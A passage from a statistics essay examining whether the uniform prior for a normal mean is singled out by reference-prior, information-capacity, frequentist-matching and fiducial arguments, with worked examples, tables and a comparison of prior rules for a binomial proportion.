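Each x stands for one complete set of readings, θ₀ is any fixed value, and π\* is any convenient starting prior. Computing f_k(θ) involves generating k sets of readings with θ as the true value, finding the posterior density at θ under the starting prior, and averaging the logarithm of that density over all such data. The function is large where repeated readings would produce a tall, narrow posterior around the true value, so the formula gives more weight to values that the experiment can locate precisely.

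For a normal mean, take π\*(θ) = 1. After k repetitions the posterior is N(x̄_k, s²/k), where x̄_k is the mean of all the readings. Its log density at θ is

−½ log(2πs²/k) − (θ − x̄_k)²/(2s²/k).

When θ is the true value, (θ − x̄_k)² averages s²/k, so the last term averages −½. Hence

E[log π\*(θ | data) | θ] = −½ log(2πs²/k) − ½ = −½ log(2πe s²/k),

which does not involve θ. With s = 2, f_k is 0.121 for k = 1 and 1.21 for k = 100, and it has the same value at every θ. The ratio f_k(θ)/f_k(θ₀) is therefore exactly 1 for every k, and the reference prior is π(θ) = 1.

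It may look as if the uniform prior came out because it went in. Starting from N(0, 4) instead shows that it did not. With s = 2 the calculation then gives

f_k(θ)/f_k(0) = exp(−θ²/(8(k + 1))).

At θ = 6 this ratio is 0.11 for one repetition, 0.96 for a hundred and above 0.999 for ten thousand. The starting prior's extra weight on small values disappears in the limit, and the result is again the uniform prior.

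The same argument covers every location model that meets the theorem's conditions, because shifting the data and θ together leaves f_k unchanged. In one of the paper's examples, a reading exceeds θ by an exponentially distributed amount. Jeffreys's rule in its usual form does not apply there, because the range of possible readings depends on θ, but the reference prior is still uniform. When the posterior does become normal in large samples, the reference prior is the same as Jeffreys's prior.

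### Why no other density does as well

Let the range have length L, and let p be any positive, continuous density on it. After many repetitions the posterior is close to N(x̄_k, s²/k) whatever p is. The exceptions are values of θ within a few multiples of s/√k of the ends, and these strips shrink to nothing as k grows. The average posterior entropy therefore approaches ½ log(2πe s²/k), and for large k

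I_k(p) ≈ ½ log(k/(2πe s²)) + H(p),

where H(p) is the entropy of the prior. The first term is the same for all priors, so the best prior is the one with the greatest entropy.

Let u = 1/L be the uniform density on the range. Its entropy is log L, and

H(u) − H(p) = ∫ p log(p/u) dθ = −∫ p log(u/p) dθ.

Since log t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1, the right-hand side is at least −∫ (u − p) dθ, which is zero because u and p both have total weight 1. Equality requires p = u everywhere. Every other prior therefore falls short of the uniform one by a fixed amount, however many repetitions there are. This holds on every bounded range, so a reference prior on the whole line must be constant.

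A triangular prior that peaks in the middle of the range and falls to zero at both ends has entropy ½ + log(L/2). This is log 2 − ½, or about 0.19 nats, less than the uniform prior's entropy, however wide the range is. When the data are already plentiful, 47% more readings would add about the same amount of information.

The expected information from the data is also lower under the exponential priors exp(aθ), which shift symmetry could not exclude without reflection symmetry, than under the uniform prior. On the range from −10 to 10, the shortfall for exp(0.1θ) is 0.15 nats. For a prior uniform in θ³, it is 0.43 nats on any range centred on zero.

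Computing the entropy in terms of θ does not affect the expected information, which stays the same under reparametrisation even though the entropy of a density changes. If the calculation used φ = θ³, the average log posterior density would vary with φ in a way that exactly offset the change in entropy. Ghosh gives the general version of the argument. For one parameter, the part of the expected information that depends on the prior is the average of log(√I(θ)/p(θ)) under p, and Jeffreys's prior maximises it.

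### One experiment on a bounded range

The discussion so far concerns the limit of infinitely many readings. Suppose instead that the laboratory will weigh the object only 25 times and wants the prior that maximises the expected information from those readings. Ghosh cites a 1989 result of Berger and Bernardo that this prior may put all its weight on finitely many points, which he calls "a far cry from a diffuse prior".

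Engineers had met the same problem in another form. A sender chooses a voltage X between −A and A, the line adds normal noise with variance 1, and the receiver observes the sum Y. The capacity of the line is the largest expected information Y can provide about X, over all distributions of X on that range. Setting X = θ/s and Y = x̄/s gives the weighing problem, with A the half-width of the range in standard errors. As Dytso, Yagli and colleagues (2019) recount in *The Capacity Achieving Distribution for the Amplitude Constrained Additive Gaussian Channel*, Smith proved in 1971 that exactly one distribution of X attains the maximum, and that it is symmetric and puts all its probability on finitely many points.

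Mattingly, Transtrum and colleagues (2017) outline the reasoning in *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model*. Let D(θ) be the divergence of the distribution of x̄ given θ from the distribution of x̄ that the prior predicts. The expected information is the average of D(θ) over the prior. If D(θ) exceeded this average at some θ, moving a little weight to that θ would increase the information. So when the prior maximizes the information, D(θ) must equal its largest value wherever the prior has any weight.

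For normal errors D is an analytic function, so its values on any short interval determine it everywhere. If the prior had weight on infinitely many points of a bounded range, those points would cluster around some point, and an analytic function that takes the same value at all of them must be constant. But D rises steadily once θ passes the end of the range, as Barletta and Dytso (2026) show in *On the Evolution of the Capacity-Achieving Input Support*. The prior can therefore have weight on only finitely many points.

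When the range spans only a few standard errors, the readings can show little more than which end θ is nearer to, so the best prior has just two points, with half its weight at each end. Liu, Xu and Xu (2026), in *Support Transitions of the Amplitude-Constrained Gaussian Channel*, locate the first changes exactly. Two points are best up to A ≈ 1.666, three up to 2.907 and four up to 4.021. The second threshold corrects a published value of 2.786. With s = 2, the thresholds correspond to ranges of ±3.3, ±5.8 and ±8.0 milligrams.

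For θ between −4 and 4 milligrams, the best prior for 25 weighings puts probability 0.43 on each end and 0.14 on zero. If the average reading is 3, the posterior probability is 0.89 that θ is 4 and 0.105 that it is 0. The probability that θ is 3 is zero, and would remain zero after any number of further weighings.

This prior is strange, but it clearly scores higher on the criterion when the range is narrow. The next table gives the expected information, in nats, from one run of 25 weighings.

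| Range of θ (mg) | Points in the best prior | Best prior | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 to 4 | 3 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| −6 to 6 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| −7.8 to 7.8 | 4 | 1.05 | 0.87 |
| −100 to 100 | at least 25 | at most 3.23 | 3.20 |

On the narrowest range, the uniform prior yields about a third less information than the best prior. On the widest, the shortfall is at most about 0.02 nats, by an upper bound on the capacity that Wang, Barletta and Dytso (2025) use in *An Improved Lower Bound on Cardinality of Support*. The result for infinitely many repetitions is therefore a good approximation for a single experiment if the range covers many standard errors.

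The best prior is discrete because the range has ends. Mattingly and colleagues note that if the normal model is placed on a circle, so that θ and the readings both wrap around, the best prior is constant even for one experiment. Rotating a prior on a circle doesn't change its expected information, and the average of several priors has at least as much expected information as those priors have on average. Averaging all the rotated copies of the best prior gives the uniform prior, so the uniform prior is at least as good. This argument fails on a bounded interval because shifting a prior pushes part of it past the end.

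### How the number of points grows

As the range widens, the points multiply and move closer together. Barletta and Dytso prove that the number of points changes by at most one at a time, and only at zero, where a point can appear or disappear, a point can split into a pair, or a pair can merge into one. Numerical work suggests that the number never falls as the range widens, but nobody has proved this.

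How fast the number grows with A is also unsettled. Dytso and colleagues proved that it is at least √(1 + 2A²/(πe)) and at most of order A². For the range ±100 milligrams, where A = 50, their bounds are 25 and about 99,000. They conjectured that the number grows in proportion to A. Wang (2025) disproved this in *Super-Linear Growth of the Capacity-Achieving Input Support*, showing that the number grows faster. Wang and colleagues then raised the lower bound to order A√log A.

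Simulations have suggested other growth laws. Mattingly and colleagues found that the number of points grows like A^(4/3), and Abbott and Machta (2017) give a heuristic derivation of this law in *A Scaling Law From Discrete to Continuous Solutions of Channel Capacity Problems*. The results probably disagree because a computer finds only priors whose information is within some tolerance of the maximum. Barletta and Dytso (2026), in *Support Size of ε-Capacity-Achieving Inputs for the Amplitude-Constrained AWGN Channel*, show that if the tolerance shrinks like 1/A or any higher power of 1/A, the smallest sufficient number of points is of order A√log A. If the tolerance shrinks exponentially, they show only that the number is between order A√log A and order A^(3/2). Simulations with different tolerances may therefore show different growth laws, none of which has to hold for the exact maximum.

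The argument over growth rates matters little for the choice of prior, because the shape of the best prior on a very wide range is clearer than its number of points. Wang reports from Zhang's 1994 thesis that, away from the ends of the range, the best prior approaches the uniform one, in the sense that both give nearly the same weight to any interval wide enough to contain many points. Near the ends, the best prior remains a row of separate points however wide the range becomes.

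### A limit on the variance instead

The question also has an answer if θ may take any value but the variance of the prior may not exceed τ². Expected information is symmetric between θ and x̄, so it equals the marginal entropy of x̄ minus the entropy of x̄ given θ. The entropy given θ is ½ log(2πe s²) for every prior. The marginal variance of x̄ is at most τ² + s², and the normal has the greatest entropy of all distributions with a given variance. Since a normal prior on θ makes x̄ marginally normal, the maximum expected information is ½ log(1 + τ²/s²), and the best prior is N(m, τ²) for any m.

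This result goes back to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. In his work, the variance limit was a limit on a transmitter's average power. With τ = 10 and s = 2, the normal prior gives an expected information of 1.63 nats. The uniform prior with the same variance, which runs from −17.3 to 17.3, gives 1.54 nats.

Repeating the experiment k times replaces s² by s²/k, and the best prior is still N(m, τ²), however large k is. So going from one experiment to infinitely many turns the row of points into the uniform prior when the range is bounded, but changes nothing when the variance is bounded. Dytso and colleagues show that when both bounds apply to a single experiment, the best prior is again concentrated on finitely many points.

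One criterion has now produced three kinds of prior, so the case for the uniform one depends on why the analyst should bound the range and take the limit. There is a fairly good reason to do this with the range. The uniform prior on ±100 milligrams, cut down to ±10, is the uniform prior on ±10, so a single function on the whole line works for every range and the analyst doesn't have to specify the bounds. Normal priors lack this property. N(0, 10000) cut down to a narrower range is not N(0, 100), so an analyst who uses a normal prior has to specify τ. Bernardo's *Reference Analysis* (2005) treats restrictions on the candidate priors as a way to include genuine knowledge, and a known prior variance would be such knowledge. An analyst who has no value for τ can let it grow, which leads back to the uniform prior.

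### Should the prior depend on the amount of data?

Mattingly and colleagues defend the priors that come from finite data. They argue that every experiment ends, so a criterion that assumes infinitely many repetitions describes a situation no scientist is in. They add that the limit is an odd basis for choosing a prior, because in the limit the posterior no longer depends on which smooth prior the analyst chose.

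They are mainly concerned with models that have many parameters, most of which are barely detectable from the data. In one example, a parameter θ between 0 and 1 is easy to measure, while n others have effects that are too small to see and that vanish as θ approaches 0. Jeffreys's rule gives θ a prior density of (n + 1)θⁿ. With nine extra parameters, it assigns probability 0.999 to values of θ above one half, although nothing the experiment can detect favours them. A prior that maximises information from finite data is largely unaffected by the extra parameters, because it puts weight only on parameter values that can nearly be distinguished using the data.

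This is a serious objection to Jeffreys's rule, and to taking the limit, in such models. It is much weaker for a single normal mean, where there are no extra parameters to distort the inference and the uniform prior comes close to maximizing the expected information from the data on any wide range.

The discrete priors have a worse problem. Abbott and Machta concede that a prior that is zero almost everywhere would be "extremely strange" as a state of knowledge. They reply that Jeffreys's prior can't be read as a state of knowledge either, since it changes when the scientist plans a different experiment, and they count a million repetitions of an experiment as a different experiment. This reply fails for a normal mean, because the uniform prior stays the same when the laboratory takes more readings, and the posterior after 25 weighings can serve as the prior for the next 75.

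The best discrete prior changes with the number of weighings, so a laboratory that extended its experiment would have to discard its earlier posterior and start again. For θ between −4 and 4 milligrams, the best prior for 25 weighings gives probability 0.14 to exactly zero. With 100 weighings, the standard error is 1, so A = 4, and the best prior has four points, none of them at zero.

Bernardo's reasons for the limit follow from what he wants a prior for. He offers reference priors as agreed standards for scientific communication, not as anyone's beliefs, and borrows a comparison with a jury from Box and Tiao. A court picks jurors who have no connection with the case, so that the testimony outweighs their earlier opinions. A prior that rules out nearly every value of θ in advance does not let the data outweigh it. Berger and colleagues therefore admit only positive, continuous densities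 as candidates, arguing that nobody would accept anything else as objective.

That requirement would not be enough without the limit. With a single experiment, one can replace each point of the discrete prior by a very narrow spike and spread a tiny amount of weight over the rest of the range. The result is positive and continuous, and its expected information can be as close to the maximum as one likes. No prior would then be best, because narrower spikes could always come closer to the maximum. The limit removes this difficulty because, with enough repetitions, any fixed set of spikes yields less expected information than a more spread-out prior.

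Another argument for the limit does not rule out discrete priors in advance. Suppose a profession must adopt one prior for a given range without knowing how many readings future laboratories will take. The three-point prior on ±4 milligrams can never yield more than its entropy, 1.00 nats, however many readings a laboratory takes. The uniform prior on the same range yields 0.42 nats from 25 weighings, 0.23 less than the best prior, but 2.32 nats from 2,500. A standard prior for every sample size should therefore be close to uniform. But a laboratory that will only ever take 25 readings, and cares only about expected information, has no reason under this criterion to adopt the uniform prior.

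## Is the uniform prior the only one whose probabilities match long-run frequencies?

The arguments from symmetry and from expected information don't address how often the resulting conclusions are right. A frequentist cares mainly about that, and might accept a prior just as a way to produce intervals with good coverage. For a normal mean with known variance, the uniform prior gives intervals whose coverage exactly equals their posterior probability, and no other prior does.

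### The usual intervals again

Whatever θ is, the sample mean is normal with mean θ and standard deviation s, so the quantity

Z = (x̄ − θ)/s

has a standard normal distribution. Statisticians call such a quantity a pivot: it involves the unknown parameter, but its distribution is known. The credible interval x̄ ± 1.96s from the uniform prior contains θ exactly when Z lies between −1.96 and 1.96, which has probability 0.95. The coverage is therefore 95% for every θ and every n, without any approximation. Frequentists derive the same interval from the pivot without a prior, and call it a confidence interval.

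Berger and colleagues define exact matching with one-sided intervals. Let q_α(x̄) be the posterior α-quantile, the value that θ falls below with posterior probability α. A prior is exactly matching if, for every α and every fixed θ, q_α(x̄) ≥ θ in a proportion α of repeated samples. Under the uniform prior, q_α(x̄) = x̄ + z_α s, where z_α is the α-quantile of the standard normal distribution. Then q_α(x̄) ≥ θ exactly when Z = (x̄ − θ)/s ≥ −z_α, and this has probability α because Z is standard normal for every fixed θ.

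One-sided p-values match as well. In the running example, the p-value for the hypothesis that θ is at most 0 is 0.067, the probability of an average of 3 or more if θ were 0. The posterior probability that θ is at most 0 is also 0.067. Fraser (2011), in *Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?*, shows that the two agree for any hypothetical value in place of 0, and for a single reading from any location model, including skewed ones. They agree because both are the same area under the error curve, computed over readings beyond the observed one for the p-value and over values of θ at or below the hypothetical value for the posterior probability.

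Two-sided intervals would give a weaker test than one-sided limits because the errors at the two ends can cancel. For example, the prior exp(0.1θ), one of the exponential family that shift symmetry could not exclude, gives the posterior N(x̄ + 0.4, 4). Its 95% interval covers θ 94.5% of the time, close to the nominal rate. But its 95% upper limit lies above θ in 96.7% of samples, and its 95% lower limit lies below θ in only 92.6%. These figures are the same for every θ, so the coverage is constant but wrong. Exact matching therefore excludes the exponential priors without assuming reflection symmetry.

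### Why no other prior matches exactly

Suppose some prior is exactly matching. Raising x̄ multiplies the posterior density by a factor that increases with θ, so it moves posterior weight upward, and q_α(x̄) rises with x̄. For a given θ, the samples with q_α(x̄) ≥ θ are therefore those in which x̄ is above some threshold c(θ). Exact coverage requires

P(x̄ ≥ c(θ) | θ) = α,

and since x̄ is N(θ, s²), the threshold has to be c(θ) = θ − z_α s. So q_α(x̄) ≥ θ exactly when x̄ + z_α s ≥ θ, which means that q_α(x̄) = x̄ + z_α s.

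This holds for every α, and the only distribution with those quantiles is N(x̄, s²). Dividing this posterior density by the likelihood leaves a constant, so the prior is uniform.

Any other prior must then miss the stated coverage for some values of θ. With a N(0, 4) prior and a sample mean x̄ whose sampling variance is 4, the 95% credible interval is x̄/2 ± 2.77, and its coverage falls far below 95% when θ is far from zero.

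| True θ (mg) | Uniform prior | N(0, 4) | N(0, 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 99.4% | 95.4% |
| 4 | 95.0% | 78.0% | 95.4% |
| 6 | 95.0% | 41.0% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 95.0% | 1.3% | 95.0% |
| 30 | 95.0% | 0.0% | 91.4% |

N(0, 4) is still a good prior if the laboratory's objects really come from a population whose excess weights follow N(0, 4). The coverage of the N(0, 4) interval, averaged over that population, is then exactly 95%, because the average coverage and the average posterior probability both equal the probability that the interval contains θ. About three-quarters of the objects have θ within 2.25 mg of zero, where the coverage is above 95%, and the rest bring the average down. The uniform prior's interval also has 95% average coverage, but it is 41% longer.

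So the case for matching depends on whether coverage should hold at each θ or only on average. Requiring it at each θ is sensible if nobody knows where the objects come from, because there is then no population to average over. If the population is known, that requirement wastes information.

### Approximate matching in large samples

Exact matching is unusual outside models with a symmetry, so most of the theory concerns large samples. The normal mean shows how it works. A smooth prior shifts the posterior by about as², or as standard errors, where a is the slope of log π near x̄. The coverage of the one-sided interval at level α is therefore roughly

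α + s · a(θ) · f(z_α),

where a(θ) is the slope of log π at θ and f is the standard normal density. Take N(0, 100) at θ = 10, where the slope is −0.1. For a 95% upper limit f(z_α) is 0.103, so with s = 2 the formula predicts a shortfall of 2.1 percentage points, and the exact coverage is 93.0%. With 2,500 readings instead of 25, the coverage is 94.8%.

Since s = σ/√n, the error of an ordinary smooth prior shrinks like 1/√n. A first-order matching prior is one whose error shrinks like 1/n. The 1/√n term vanishes at every θ only if the slope a(θ) is zero everywhere, so only the uniform prior qualifies.

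Welch and Peers found the general condition for a single parameter in 1963:

d/dθ [π(θ)/√I(θ)] = 0.

The only solution to the matching equation is π ∝ √I, which is Jeffreys's rule. Ghosh gives an intuitive reason, close to Box and Tiao's argument for the same prior. In large samples, the function g(θ) whose slope is √I(θ) is approximately the mean in a normal location model, so the probabilities from a uniform prior on g(θ) nearly match long-run frequencies. That prior is proportional to √I(θ) when written in terms of θ.

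Second-order matching reduces the error to the order of n^(−3/2). It requires a further equation, which Ghosh credits to later work by Mukerjee and co-authors:

⅓ · d/dθ [π(θ)g₃(θ)/I(θ)²] + d²/dθ² [π(θ)/I(θ)] = 0.

Here I is the Fisher information in one reading, and g₃ is minus the average third derivative of that reading's log density. In a location model I and g₃ are both constant, so a constant π makes both terms zero. For a normal mean, g₃ is itself zero because the log density is quadratic. In other models, Jeffreys's prior can fail this second-order condition. Those models have no second-order matching prior, because only Jeffreys's prior meets the first-order condition. Ghosh gives the example of the correlation between two normal variables with known means and variances.

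These equations assume that the range of possible data does not depend on the parameter. Yoshioka and Tanaka (2025), in *The differential structure shared by probability and moment matching priors*, derive conditions for a class of models where it does.

If σ is also unknown, the matching prior is no longer unique. Ghosh shows that, for inference about the mean, every joint prior that depends only on σ satisfies the first-order matching condition and, in symmetric models, the second-order one. Exact matching is a stricter requirement, which Jeffreys's preferred prior, 1/σ, meets by reproducing the usual t intervals.

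### Fisher's fiducial argument and Lindley's theorem

R. A. Fisher, who rejected uniform priors, wanted a probability distribution for θ without any prior. His fiducial argument, which he introduced in 1930, starts from the same pivot. Write the model as

x̄ = θ + sZ, with Z standard normal.

If Z keeps its standard normal distribution after x̄ is observed, then θ = x̄ − sZ has the distribution N(x̄, s²). This is the posterior from the uniform prior, although the argument uses no prior. *Fiducial, confidence and objective Bayesian posterior distributions for a multidimensional parameter* (2016) gives the general result that a location parameter's fiducial distribution is its posterior under a constant prior.

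According to *Fiducial theory and optimal inference* (2013), Fisher interpreted the fiducial distribution the way a Bayesian interprets a posterior, as the state of knowledge about θ after the experiment. He could therefore use it to find the probability of any statement about θ. Confidence intervals do not allow this, because their guarantee applies to the procedure that generates them.

The weak step in the fiducial argument is the assumption that Z is still standard normal after the weighing. Z is random beforehand, but once x̄ is observed to be 3, Z equals (3 − θ)/2, a fixed but unknown number. *Frameworks for prior-free posterior probabilistic inference* (2014) argues that this assumption requires information beyond the model and the data, so the fiducial argument is not really free of a prior.

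Dennis Lindley made the connection exact in 1958. Let F(x; θ) be the probability of a reading of at most x, and suppose it falls as θ rises. The fiducial density of θ is then −∂F/∂θ. The posterior density is π(θ)(∂F/∂x)/m(x), where m(x) is the integral of the prior times the likelihood. The two agree for all x and θ only if

−(∂F/∂θ)/(∂F/∂x) = π(θ)/m(x).

The left-hand side measures how far x must move, per unit increase in θ, to keep F the same. For a normal mean, with x̄ in the role of x, that distance is one unit, so the left-hand side is 1 and π(θ) = m(x̄). A function of θ alone can equal a function of x̄ alone only if both are constant, so the prior is again uniform.

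In other models, the ratio splits into a function of θ divided by a function of x only if F depends on x and θ through a difference M(x) − H(θ), where M and H have slopes m and π. In that case M(x) follows a location model with parameter H(θ), and the prior is uniform on H(θ). A fiducial distribution is thus a posterior only if the model is a location model after relabelling the data and the parameter. *Fiducial and Posterior Sampling* (2020) points out that the theorem needs a restrictive definition of the fiducial distribution, based on a smooth distribution function F.

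Lindley took his theorem as evidence against the fiducial and confidence approaches, since outside location models they contradict every Bayesian analysis. Fraser thinks it counts equally against Bayesian analysis with default priors, which has no support from long-run frequencies outside those models. One of his examples corresponds to a balance whose readings scatter slightly more as the weight grows. He finds that no fixed prior can then match the confidence limits at every level with an error smaller than order 1/n, so the prior would have to depend on the data. Even in a normal model with constant variance, matching can fail for curved functions of several means, such as the length of their vector.

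The theorem cannot settle the dispute for the normal mean itself, because the two approaches always give the same interval and the dispute is about why those intervals work.

### Does the calibration belong to the prior?

In *Inferential Models*, Chuanhai Liu (2026) accepts that the uniform prior gives good intervals for a normal mean but denies that this makes it an objective probability distribution for θ. The 95% coverage follows from the known distribution of the pivot (x̄ − θ)/s, and the proof never uses the prior. Liu argues that good intervals therefore don't guarantee that every posterior probability has objective meaning. Fraser similarly objects that Bayes's formula turns two genuine distributions into a third, but if one input is a mathematical convenience, the output need not describe anything.

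Some posterior probabilities under the uniform prior are misleading for a fixed θ. When s = 2, the posterior density never exceeds 0.2 per milligram, so the claim that θ is within 0.1 mg of zero has posterior probability below 0.04 for every possible sample. If θ is exactly 0, the laboratory will therefore always give a probability above 0.96 to the false claim that θ is more than 0.1 mg from zero.

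Liu's alternative is a method called inferential models, developed with Ryan Martin. It begins with the equation x̄ = θ + sZ, as Fisher did, but leaves the randomness in Z until the last step:

1. The weighing had one particular value of Z, which nobody observed. Predict it with a random set. Draw Z′ from the standard normal distribution and take all values z with |z| ≤ |Z′|.
2. Translate the set into values of θ. This gives the random interval x̄ ± s|Z′|.
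3. For any claim about θ, compute its belief, the probability that this interval lies wholly inside the claim, and its plausibility, the probability that the interval overlaps the claim.

With x̄ = 3 and s = 2, the claim that θ is positive has belief 0.866 and plausibility 1, and its posterior probability is 0.933. The claim that θ is within 0.1 of zero has belief 0 and plausibility 0.147, and its posterior probability is 0.013. The method guarantees that a true claim has plausibility α or less in at most a proportion α of samples. The values of θ with plausibility above 0.05 form the interval (−0.92, 6.92), which is the same as the 95% posterior interval.

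Objective Bayesians such as Berger and colleagues can concede much of Liu's objection, because they recommend the uniform prior only as a convention. The objection applies fully to someone like Jaynes, who takes the prior to describe complete ignorance.

A Bayesian can answer that the low probability in the 0.1 mg claim is right for the average it refers to. If true values were spread evenly over a wide range, then among all the occasions when 25 readings averaged about 3, θ would be within 0.1 of zero about 1.3% of the time. The posterior averages over θ for a given sample, whereas Liu averages over samples for a fixed θ. But the laboratory has no evidence that true values are spread evenly, and the 1.3% depends on that assumption while the 95% coverage does not. I think Liu is right about this. However, a laboratory that wants to minimize an expected loss needs one probability for θ > 0,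 and Liu's "between 0.866 and 1" may not be enough to make the decision.

Berger and colleagues also reply more generally that coverage can be a poor guide to the data in hand. In their example, each of two readings is θ + 1 or θ − 1 with equal probability. If the readings differ, their average is θ. If they agree, θ is equally likely to be one above or one below them, and a statistician might guess one below. This procedure is right 75% of the time overall, but anyone who has seen the readings knows that the chance is 100% if they differ and 50% if they agree. The uniform prior gives these two figures automatically.

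Liu's framework can handle such cases because it conditions on any feature of the data that reveals the errors without involving θ, such as the difference between the two readings. In the normal model, the corresponding features are the deviations xᵢ − x̄, which are independent of x̄. The 95% coverage therefore also holds among samples with any given pattern of deviations, so the Bayesian has no advantage.

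Liu's wider case against formal priors relies on other models. For example, the prior from Jeffreys's rule for a normal correlation depends on which part of the data the analyst uses first, as it did with the two instruments measuring a particle's mass.

### When the mean cannot be negative

Exact matching also requires that θ can be any real number. Suppose the laboratory finds the weight θ of the residue on a used filter by comparing the filter with an identical clean one. The weight cannot be negative, but the average reading x̄ can be. The natural adjustment is to cut the uniform prior off at zero. The posterior is then N(x̄, s²) with its negative part removed and the rest rescaled to have total probability 1.

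Coverage is worst for one-sided lower limits. The posterior now has all its weight above zero, so its 5% quantile is always positive. Fraser shows that the 95% lower limit therefore has zero coverage if θ is 0. For s = 2, I calculate a coverage of 67% at θ = 0.2 and 94.6% at θ = 2. The failure is confined to small values of θ, but those are the values that matter in a search for a faint signal.

The shortest two-sided interval does much better. *On the frequentist coverage of Bayesian credible intervals for lower bounded means* (Marchand, Strawderman and colleagues, 2008) reports Roe and Woodroofe's result that this interval, with posterior probability 1 − α, has coverage of at least (1 − α)/(1 + α). Zhang and Woodroofe proved the same bound for unknown variance, and *On the behavior of Bayesian credible intervals for some restricted parameter space* extends it to other symmetric models with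 a single peak.

The bound is easy to check from the formulas that Marchand and colleagues give. Measure everything in standard errors, so that x = x̄/s and t = θ/s, and let Φ be the standard normal distribution function. Define d by Φ(d) = 1/(1 + α). If x ≤ d, the interval starts at 0. If x > d, it is x ± r, where

Φ(r) = ½ + ½(1 − α)Φ(x).

Both ends of the interval rise with x. It lies wholly above t when x is greater than some value a, whose own interval starts at t. Since a ≥ d, Φ(a) is at least 1/(1 + α), and the probability of this kind of miss is

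½ − ½(1 − α)Φ(a) ≤ ½ − ½(1 − α)/(1 + α) = α/(1 + α).

The interval lies wholly below t when x < b, where b is the value of x whose interval ends at t. If b > d, the same calculation gives the same upper bound. If b ≤ d, the posterior at x = b has probability α above t, so Φ(b − t) = αΦ(b), which is again at most α/(1 + α). The total probability of a miss is therefore at most 2α/(1 + α), and the coverage is at least (1 − α)/(1 + α).

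For a 95% interval this guarantees 90.5% coverage. The true minimum is higher because the two kinds of miss do not reach their limits at the same θ. Marchand and colleagues prove that coverage is lowest at t = 2d, where it is between 1 − 3α/2 and 1 − 3α/2 + α²/(1 + α). For a 90% interval the minimum is about 85.9%. For a 95% interval with s = 2, coverage is 95.2% at θ = 0, 97.4% at θ = 2, 92.7% at its lowest point, θ = 6.7, and 94.9% by θ = 10. More readings do not raise the minimum, but they move the θ where it occurs closer to zero, so coverage at any fixed positive θ tends to 95%.

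A frequentist can keep exact coverage by taking the usual interval and discarding the negative part, but sometimes nothing is left. In 1998 the physicists Gary Feldman and Robert Cousins proposed intervals that are never empty. For each θ, they rank the possible averages by the ratio of the likelihood at θ to the highest likelihood at any permitted value, and accept averages from the top of the ranking until their total probability is 95%. The interval consists of every θ for which the observed average is accepted. Its coverage is exact for every θ ≥ 0.

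| Average reading (mg) | Uniform prior cut off at 0 | Feldman and Cousins | Usual interval, negative part removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 to 1.84 | 0 to 1.00 | empty |
| 0 | 0 to 3.92 | 0 to 3.92 | 0 to 3.92 |
| 3 | 0 to 6.36 | 0 to 6.92 | 0 to 6.92 |
| 4 | 0.40 to 7.60 | 0.71 to 7.92 | 0.08 to 7.92 |
| 10 | 6.08 to 13.92 | 6.08 to 13.92 | 6.08 to 13.92 |

An average of −5 is improbable for any permitted θ, and mostly shows that the laboratory was unlucky. It seems odd to conclude that θ is below 1 mg from this average, when θ could be nearly 4 mg given an average of 0 from the same balance. The prior cut off at zero has the same tendency to a lesser degree. Liu describes an "elastic" version of his method, which stretches the random set just far enough to reach a permitted value. This version gives the last column of the table, where the single point 0 replaces the empty interval.

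No other prior can restore exact matching. Matching at positive values of θ would require the posterior probability of θ ≤ t to be Φ((t − x̄)/s) for every t > 0, which leaves a probability of Φ(−x̄/s) at zero. To produce that probability, the prior would need a point mass at zero in addition to its uniform density of 1 per milligram. With s = 2, the point mass would have to be 2.5 if the readings averaged 0 and 1.0 if they averaged 3, so the laboratory could not choose it before seeing the data. The Fisher information is constant over the permitted values, so Jeffreys's rule still gives the uniform prior.

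## Why do the criteria agree here, and does their agreement settle the matter?

The three preceding sections showed that symmetry, expected information and long-run coverage, which are quite different ideas, each lead to the uniform prior. If the three criteria were independent, their agreement would be impressive, much as a result from three laboratories is more convincing than a result from one. We can check how independent they are by applying them to a second model, where they disagree.

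The second model is n trials with the same unknown probability p of success. Beta(a, b) denotes the prior with density proportional to p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(b−1). After x successes the posterior is Beta(a + x, b + n − x). Its mean, (a + x)/(a + b + n), is also the probability that the next trial succeeds.

Ghosh works out most of the rules for both models, including two not yet discussed. Moment matching chooses the prior that keeps the posterior mean as close as possible to the maximum-likelihood estimate, the parameter value that maximizes the likelihood. Hartigan's maximum-likelihood prior has a similar aim, and in these two models it equals the Fisher information itself instead of its square root. The last column of the table gives the posterior mean of p after 10 trials without a success.

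| Rule | Normal mean θ | Proportion p | Mean of p after 0 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's uniform prior | constant | Beta(1, 1) | 0.083 |
| Jeffreys's rule | constant | Beta(½, ½) | 0.045 |
| Reference prior | constant | Beta(½, ½) | 0.045 |
| First-order matching | constant | Beta(½, ½) | 0.045 |
| Second-order matching | constant | none exists | – |
| Chi-square divergence | constant | Beta(¼, ¼) | 0.024 |
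| Moment matching | constant | Beta(0, 0) | no posterior |
| Hartigan's maximum-likelihood prior | constant | Beta(0, 0) | no posterior |

For the proportion, the estimates differ by a factor of three and a half, and two rules give no answer because the weight near p = 0 stays infinite after ten failures. The differences shrink quickly with more data. After 30 successes in 100 trials, the four Beta priors in the table have posterior means between 0.300 and 0.304. (The matching entries for p are formal solutions of the matching equations. Exact coverage jumps up and down as p changes, because the number of successes is a whole number.)

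The last two rules also depend on the choice of parameter. Moment matching gives Beta(½, ½) when applied to the log odds of success, and Hartigan's rule gives Beta(1, 1). The same is true for the normal mean. Applying moment matching to θ³ requires the posterior mean of θ³ to stay close to x̄³. The prior that achieves this is proportional to 1/|θ|, which has infinite weight around zero and gives no proper posterior. So "constant" in the second column is the result of applying the rule to θ itself.

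### Where the agreement comes from

All the rules in the table except second-order matching fix the slope of the log prior by a formula of one type:

d log π/dθ = A · I′(θ)/I(θ) + B · g₃(θ)/I(θ).

Here I′ is the slope of the Fisher information I, and g₃ is the third-derivative term from the second-order matching equation. The rules differ only in the numbers A and B. Laplace's prior has A = B = 0. Jeffreys's rule, the reference prior and first-order matching have A = ½ and B = 0. The chi-square rule has A = −¼ and B = ½, moment matching has A = 0 and B = ½, and Hartigan's rule has A = 1 and B = 0.

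For a proportion, I(p) = 1/(p(1 − p)), and a short calculation gives

I′/I = (2p − 1)/(p(1 − p)) and g₃/I = 2(2p − 1)/(p(1 − p)).

Integrating the formula then gives a Beta prior with both parameters equal to 1 − A − 2B, which matches every entry in the third column except the missing one.

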